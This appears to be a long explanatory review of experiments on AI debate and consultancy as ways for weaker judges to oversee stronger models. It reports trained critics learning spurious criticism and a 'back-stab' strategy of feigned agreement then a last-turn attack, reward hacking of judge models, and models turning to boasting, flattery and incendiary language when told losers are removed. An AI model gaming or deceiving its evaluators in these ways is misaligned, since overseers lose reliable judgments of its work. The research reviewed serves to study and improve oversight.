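| Format | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
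|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the only statistically significant change in the table (p = 0.028). It is evidence that reading a debate can correct mistaken beliefs, and debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. But this group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only nine points. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

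Carro and colleagues also tested whether people would apply what they had learned to related questions. After a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as on the question they had read about. The paper concludes that the benefit transfers, but the statistics don't support this. The result was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the difference between the two debate formats could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

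Confident answers were more likely to be correct. People who had read a debate on the question they were asked answered correctly 61.3% of the time. Those who were at least 85% confident were correct 75.0% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

Voting produced the highest accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped these individual answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements are significant, but most of the gain came from reading the debate. The people in these groups were already right about 61% of the time individually, so a simple majority added about one point and weighting added about four. Discussing the question for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy.

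### Model judges and panels

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of which already knew a lot about the topics.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.068), and it did about as badly after consultancy. Among the small open models, reading the debates lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

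Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The facts were probably in these models' training data, so debate had little to add. It could still mislead a judge that was too weak to evaluate the arguments.

To imitate people with prior opinions, the researchers also instructed models to hold the true or false general belief. Debate mostly reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it held the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it held the false one. The model changed its mind more often with a single consultant, which lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the false one. A debate always contains a case for what the judge already thinks, which may make it easier to ignore the other side. Other models reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's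 accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%.

Carro and colleagues then tested whether panels of model judges would be harder to fool. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and an incorrect one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Correct minorities gave way more often even though they were more confident on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for confidence (p = 0.22). These results come only from model panels, so they don't show that people would behave the same way.

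Forcing the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Minorities with the wrong answer gave it up more often than minorities with the right one. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the benefit came from the different models or the personas.

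### Easy comparisons and untrained debaters

The human studies in which debate did better compared it with standard consultancy, where the consultant is assigned a side. That baseline may be too easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that instead used open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it believes. None of the oversight methods tested gave people an overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The human experiments by Carro and colleagues don't provide one, because their consultant was also assigned a side.

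The formats also make dishonest debating easier than it needs to be. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues used cross-examination, so their debaters could still shift between meanings as the iceberg debater did. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this less structured kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

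Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a better dishonest strategy or given up too easily. Analysing the transcripts can't settle this, because someone would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. More skilled debaters would make fewer mistakes when arguing honestly, but they would also be better at lying.

GPT-4's clumsiness in 2023 is no longer a good guide to what AI debaters can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and found the AI systems more persuasive than even the experts. Claude Opus 4.5, which argued in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, is also far more capable than GPT-4 was. But it received only instructions, and was neither rewarded for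 winning nor told what the judge believed. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could learn which false intuitions people tend to share and how to exploit them, but no debater in these experiments had that opportunity.

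## Experiments with model judges and untrained debaters

Model judges are cheap and retain no memory of a story from an earlier session, so researchers can run thousands of debates with them and change one thing at a time. Researchers can also test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. Several groups have done this with existing models by prompting the debaters, or by sampling many arguments and keeping the best, without training the debaters to win.

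### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used hard questions from QuALITY, the collection that Michael and colleagues had used with human debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

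| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story.

Khan and colleagues then built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, mostly by changing how many arguments each one sampled. They held a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When two copies of the same model debated, judges were also more accurate if the model was persuasive.

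In consultancy, by contrast, sampling more arguments made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models tuned to be honest already argue well for the truth and badly for falsehoods, so they have more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods. A consultant also has no opponent to point out what it omits. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant.

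These results are encouraging, because best-of-N sampling selects arguments that please the judge and could easily have selected more persuasive false arguments. But the results depended heavily on the quotation checker. Weaker debaters invented more quotations, while stronger ones used longer, genuine ones. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy fell, because the wrong side could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was higher than with both, so the debaters' own reasoning helped the wrong side more than the right side.

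The model judges also had weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In one tournament, debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer ones earned higher ratings. Judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident in both verdicts. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits to counter the preference for length and judged every debate in both orders to counter the preference for position, but these remedies work only for biases that the designers already know about.

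Another problem was that the debaters often gave up. A model assigned the wrong answer might concede, or point out the error in its own case. Such an argument is deliberately weak but not strategic, since the model's earlier training discouraged it from arguing for falsehoods. Concessions also inflate the results, because a judge will be right every time if the wrong side always concedes. This is less of a problem with QuALITY than with most question sets, since a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues could not stop the concessions on mathematics and general knowledge by rewriting the prompt. Small changes in wording also affected how often models conceded, and one edit to the consultant's prompt produced concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

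### When nothing is hidden

Hiding the story from the judge makes debate look better, because a debater may only need to quote the right passage. If the question is why a character sold her ship, one genuine quotation about her debts may settle it, but a judge with the story could have found that line without a debate. Comparing the judge's accuracy with guessing can't separate the benefit of seeing the right passage from help with reasoning.

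Missing evidence is a realistic problem, because a supervisor may not have time to read everything an AI system has read. But future systems may also reason better than their supervisors, and debate is supposed to help with that too.

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten standard benchmarks. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best way of asking the model directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debate also didn't help when GPT-4 played the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 was the judge.

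Kenton and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

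With a hidden article, debate helped all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But even the weak judges did best when Kenton and colleagues simply gave them the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results compared with answering alone were mixed:

- Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
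- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, was less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the arguments and that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not need them. The two judges of intermediate strength, which are the best guide to supervising a stronger system, gained little or nothing. Results with more recent model judges are just as uneven. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved after reading debates, while small open models got worse.

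Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned the judge models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so a little training as judges might help. When they asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

In these experiments, several features that should matter if debaters are behaving strategically had no significant effect. Three turns were no better than one. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters somewhat more persuasive but judges no more accurate. Letting one debater see the other's argument before replying made no clear difference, even though the second speaker then had the last word. This is weak evidence against a last-mover advantage, because nobody had rewarded these debaters for using one. A critic has to plan ahead to hold back its attack until the end, and a prompted model may never try to do this.

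### The handicapped consultant

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this was standard consultancy, in which the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge that believes everything it hears will therefore be right 50% of the time, however capable the consultant is. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it thinks is correct, and is right on 80% of questions, the same judge will be right 80% of the time.

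To make a fairer comparison, Kenton and colleagues selected consultancies where the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They did the same for debate, treating the debater with the matching answer as the one that had chosen its side. Debate then lost its advantage in accuracy. Judges were about equally accurate with both methods when nothing was hidden from them, and more accurate with consultancy when an article was hidden.

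The two methods still led to different mistakes. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly more likely to reject a correct answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Consider some invented figures for a model that answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy |
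|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74% |
| Open debate | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74% |

Judge accuracy is the same for debate and consultancy, but only training with debate would favour correct answers. In the consultancy row, correct and wrong answers each earn a reward 90% of the time.

### Adding a critic that can agree

Elasky and colleagues built on this in May 2026 by making open consultancy their main baseline and hiding nothing from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A stronger model proposed a solution to each task. In debate, a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone. A weaker model from the same developer then decided whether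 the solution was correct.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of a proposer's solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

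Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, and by 14.0 points for the larger of two Qwen pairs. It made no significant difference for the smaller Qwen pair or for OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B. With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy did better for the larger Qwen pair, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points.

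Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the programming experiments, adding a second consultant did not have the same effect, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Critics mostly erred by failing to object, especially on the logic puzzles, and rarely invented flaws. They had no reason to invent them, because they were not rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

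### Checking a claim or repeating it

Suppose the critic says that a program gives the wrong output when the input list is empty. A judge can check this by tracing the program on an empty list. Or it can treat the objection as testimony and decide whether to believe the critic or the proposer, who stands by the solution. If the critic is wrong, only a judge that traces the program will find out.

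Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked anything themselves. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges did so in 88% to 100% of the cases reviewed, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the judge in the smaller Qwen pair, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. Seeing an opponent's argument seems to have made these two judges less careful.

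Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the two pairs that didn't benefit, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

In June 2026, they rewrote their accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and added three pairs on competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairs. "Answer alone" means the judge saw the solution without any defence of it.

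| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
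| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts the gpt-oss pair as a success for debate in mathematics, because debate beat consultancy by more than six points. But that judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and debate only corrected for that. For the larger Qwen pair, about two thirds of debate's advantage in mathematics also came from consultancy doing badly. Even a consultant that chooses its own answer can therefore be an easy baseline to beat. The gains in the first three rows are more convincing, because debate also beats showing the judge only the answer by 15 to 19 points.

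Nearly all of the benefit comes from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that benefited on code and logic, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later exchanges 94% to 99% of the time. For grading one answer, a single critique would work as well and use less compute. However, these debaters were not rewarded for useful rebuttals, so trained debaters may use the extra turns differently.

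The later version also changes the explanation, putting more weight on a minimum level of judge capability. Below that level, a judge summarises arguments instead of checking them, or makes elementary arithmetic mistakes when it checks them. The level depends on the subject, since debate beat consultancy with the gpt-oss judge in mathematics but not in programming. The critic still has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

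New figures in the post cast doubt on how much even the stronger judges were checking. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The post concedes that judges were probably "just rubber stamping", although their prompts told them to solve the problem themselves. The earlier review had found this judge doing its own checking in 98% of cases, but a judge can work through a problem and still be swayed by the critic. The critic also tends to be wrong on the hardest questions, where the judge would have struggled anyway. Since both models come from one family, they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues planned to test pairs from different developers.

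### Debate or assisted grading?

Julian Michael raised two objections in the comments on the post. One was that macro-F1 can favour a judge for dividing its verdicts more evenly between "correct" and "wrong", and consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect was too small to explain their results. If two judges answered at random, one saying "correct" as often as the larger Qwen judge did after debate and the other as often as it did after consultancy, their macro-F1 scores would differ by only about one point on the programming problems. They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one, and is zero for any judge that answers at random. Debate beat consultancy on this measure in all five pairs they count as successes. The gains in ordinary accuracy were smaller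 than those in macro-F1, at 8 to 11 points on code and logic and 2.5 to 5 points in mathematics.

His other objection, mentioned earlier, was that this is closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that description. They chose a collaborative game so that neither side would have to defend something it thought false. Their results therefore measure how much a weak judge gains from an honest second opinion. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer would be a harder test, especially for judges that tend to adopt the critic's conclusion.

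### Searching a tree of arguments

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to imitate such a contest. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a question and sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 pieces of text for one question and cost about $500. For each branch of this tree, the researchers asked a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, whether the solution was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

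They could then calculate what would happen if each side chose its moves more or less carefully. A best-of-10 proposer draws ten solutions at random from the 50 and keeps the one with the highest score. It picks the top-rated solution about 18% of the time and one of the top ten about 89% of the time. The critic chooses in the same way but selects the lowest score. The calculation works backwards, first finding how each solution fares against the critic and then applying the proposer's choice.

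In an invented example of what a critic can contribute, solution A is wrong but well presented, and solution B is right. The critic has two possible critiques of each solution.

| | Judge's score with no critique | Score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B (right) | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Without a critic, a proposer that picks the option more likely to win chooses A. If the critic picks a critique at random, B becomes the better choice. If the critic picks its strongest critique instead, B's advantage grows, but the proposer still chooses B, so its accuracy doesn't change.

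On programming problems with no critic, choosing solutions more carefully made the judge more likely to approve them, but fewer of them were correct, so its approvals were more often wrong. This is over-fitting, in which the proposer gets better at satisfying the judge and worse at the task. On grid puzzles, however, the same selection raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic made the judge less generous and raised the proposer's accuracy on the programming problems and on proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs while making the judge more likely to approve them. Giving the proposer more time to think was less effective than debate on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but more effective on the proofs.

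Choosing the critiques more carefully made no measurable difference overall, though it may still have an effect. The main results come from only 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as they depend more on a few extreme critiques. An ordinary critique may also have removed most of the over-fitting, leaving little for a better one to remove. According to one analysis in a follow-up comment on the study, most of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging over more opinions, and little from picking the harshest critique.

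On five of the ten programming problems, careful selection helped because it found critiques with a numerical counterexample. One problem asked how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point on a set of branches. A proposed solution used a formula that happened to fit the example in the question. Two critiques tested it on a smaller case, three points in a row starting from the middle, where the formula gives 6. One critique's own calculation also gave 6, so it could only assert that the formula must fail somewhere, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

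The true figure is 5. The first move always reaches one end of the row, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The second critique was right that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room to work out the number itself. If a critic learned that confident arithmetic persuades such a judge, it would have little reason to get the arithmetic right or to criticise only solutions that were wrong.

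Under its prompt, the critic's only job was to argue that the solution was wrong, and it was not allowed to concede, so every critique of a correct solution was spurious by design. In the strongest critique from another published example, the critic announced a "concrete failing case", worked through it, found that the program gave the right answer and suggested that a longer case might still go wrong. Critics also had to think aloud, and a judge who has seen several objections fail may distrust the one that is sound. This could have hidden some of the benefit of a better critic, since a real flaw would often have appeared at the end of a list of false ones.

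Best-of-N can't show whether a critic would develop a general habit of bluffing. It chooses an answer separately for each question, whereas training carries over whatever worked on one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its results with full training runs.

### What a threat does to debaters' conduct

A critic told never to concede still mostly argued about the solution. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a prompt turns multi-agent debate, normally a cooperative group discussion, into a high-stakes competition. The prompt told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that losers would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

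Another model rated each answer for puffery (exaggerated praise of one's own proposal), incendiary tone (using fear, anger or urgency in place of reasons), aggressiveness (belittling opponents) and sycophancy (flattering the judge or other models). The score for competitive behaviour in the table covers all four. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on a fact-finding task and factuality on the two open-ended tasks, where they extracted claims from each answer and checked them against web searches.

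| Task | Measure | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Fact-finding | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

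The threat made the models more competitive on all three tasks, and much more so on those with no single correct answer. Puffery increased most, followed by incendiary language and then aggressiveness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, while Claude Opus 4 became the most incendiary. On the persuasive essays, answers drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%.

Models will produce provocative arguments without being trained to, if the prompt describes a fight for survival. They may have been playing the part the prompt gave them. The experiment doesn't show that provocation works, because Ma and colleagues counted insults and boasts but didn't test whether they persuaded anyone. When the models voted on one another's proposals, the results roughly matched their standing on a public leaderboard, which suggests that quality still mattered. But the voting became more strategic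 as the rounds went on, and models increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves.

The fair judge in the last column commented on each proposal after every round, using criteria such as correctness and clarity. The comments reduced competitive behaviour on every task and restored some of the lost factuality, but they lowered accuracy on the fact-finding task from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs.

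Another experiment used a biased judge, which praised some models and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. Insults and incendiary language still fell, but flattery increased sharply, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. These models had only the judge's comments to go on, and they adjusted to its bias within a few rounds.

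## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Training runs give the most direct evidence on whether bad arguments help win debates, because a debater trained on the judge's verdicts learns to argue in whatever way has won before.

The first runs used stories that the judge could not read. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), copies of Claude 2 defended assigned answers to questions from QuALITY, each writing one argument without seeing the other's. Training made the debaters win more often, but stronger debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, but that improvement came from the judge.

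Arnesen and colleagues got a clearer result in 2024. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate before a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on people's verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end. The fully trained debater won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater faced each other. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

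Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of the debaters almost exactly matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the consultants matched much less closely (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

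Arnesen and colleagues think that an opponent makes such tricks less effective, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one. Letting the two sides answer each other mattered much less. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy, where neither side responds to the other, and one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones.

These debaters could not choose which answer to defend, so the runs could not show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers. Two experiments in 2026 let a proposer choose its own answer and rewarded a critic whenever the judge rejected that answer.

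### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

One of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, had copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B debate the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. The long version added a rebuttal from the proposer and then a final response from the critic.

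Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it rose most when the reward came from the true answers, less with debate, and least with no critic. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge could recognise nearly every correct solution from the start. These debaters learned quickly, whereas the small prover and estimator models that Guan and Hou trained hardly changed.

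Some of what the debaters learned made the judges less accurate. About 50 steps into training on the long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy began to fall sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate. This criticism was spurious when the solution was correct, and the critic could make it without working on the problem because it would fit any solution.

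In the long debates, the critic also learned to hide its attack. Its first critique said the solution appeared correct, but its final turn declared the solution wrong. The researchers call this the back-stab strategy, which combines a deliberately weak first turn with the advantage of moving last. The critic developed it in training, even though the prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

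The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic always gained by persuading the judge to reject the solution, and nothing rewarded it for being honest. The critic also had the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or adding a last round in which both debaters write their closing statements at the same time.

Neither remedy is sure to work. The penalty resembles Demski's penalty for a failed bluff, and it still requires somebody to decide which critiques are spurious, which the Llama judge could not do. Simultaneous closing statements would stop the critic from adapting its ending to the proposer's, but the critic could still save its attack for that round, when the proposer could answer only by guessing the attack in advance. The researchers don't know whether such repairs would produce a sound game or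 whether each one would just expose a subtler trick.

A more direct way to discourage bluffing is to check the alleged flaw separately. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that it expects a piece of writing to fail, and an outside validator checks whether it does. The result trains both the writer and the critic. If the critic says that a biography gives the wrong birth year, for example, the validator looks up the year, so the critic gains nothing by complaining forcefully. Debate is meant for tasks where such a validator may not exist, but requiring critics to name something specific could still give a weak judge less to assess.

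The comparison between debate and consultancy in the Qwen runs is tentative. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also didn't test a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned. The change in the critic's behaviour is better supported, because it is visible in the transcripts and similar behaviour appeared with both judges.

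### Why the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse

The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers. This happened because the proposer made eight attempts at each question in training, and each attempt counted as good or bad relative to the average reward of the eight. Its improvement therefore depended on how much more often the judge accepted a correct solution than a wrong one.

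Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones. Being correct then raises the proposer's expected reward by 0.20. If a harsh critic lowers these rates to 35% and 15%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but being correct still adds 0.20. The incentive to be correct disappears only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, for example because the critic always wins.

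A judge's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether its verdicts are useful for training. This matters for the second experiment, which measured the judge differently.

### Training with and without an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training runs with a stronger model and harder problems. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward. The main danger of RLAIF is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward instead of doing the task better. They wanted to know whether a critic would prevent this.

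The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

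The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. Both could reason privately first. The judge then voted eight times on the final answer, and these votes determined the proposer's share of the reward, r, with the critic receiving 1 − r. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one proposer without a critic and another on the true answers, the latter to give an approximate upper limit on performance. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure results.

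They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Write TP for the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN for correct solutions it rejects, FP for wrong solutions it accepts and TN for wrong solutions it rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

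Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. MCC falls whether the judge becomes too generous or too harsh, as these invented figures for 80 correct and 20 wrong solutions illustrate.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC | Difference in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 76 | 6 | 90% | 0.68 | 65 points |
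| Too generous | 78 | 17 | 81% | 0.23 | 12.5 points |
| Too harsh | 32 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 30 points |

The last column shows the proposer's incentive to be correct. The generous and harsh judges have almost the same MCC, but the harsh one provides more than twice the incentive, even though it is much less accurate. So a judge misled by the critic can still be better for training than one misled by the proposer.

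### What "45% of the gap" means

On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with rewards from the true answers. The critic therefore added 2.11 percentage points to the peak, and the true answers added 4.67. Dividing the two gives the 45% of the gap that Kenton and colleagues say debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

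The improvement is about 21 extra correct answers per 1,000 problems, which is smaller than the percentage makes it sound. The percentage also depends on a ceiling from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same improvement would close about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%. They warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

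The results after the peak matter more, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without an answer key, so they need a method that is safe to continue past that point. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

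Some of this stability could come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly may take longer to learn to fool the judge.

They also matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to test whether the two sides had kept learning. The proposer seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training, and the critic after about 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

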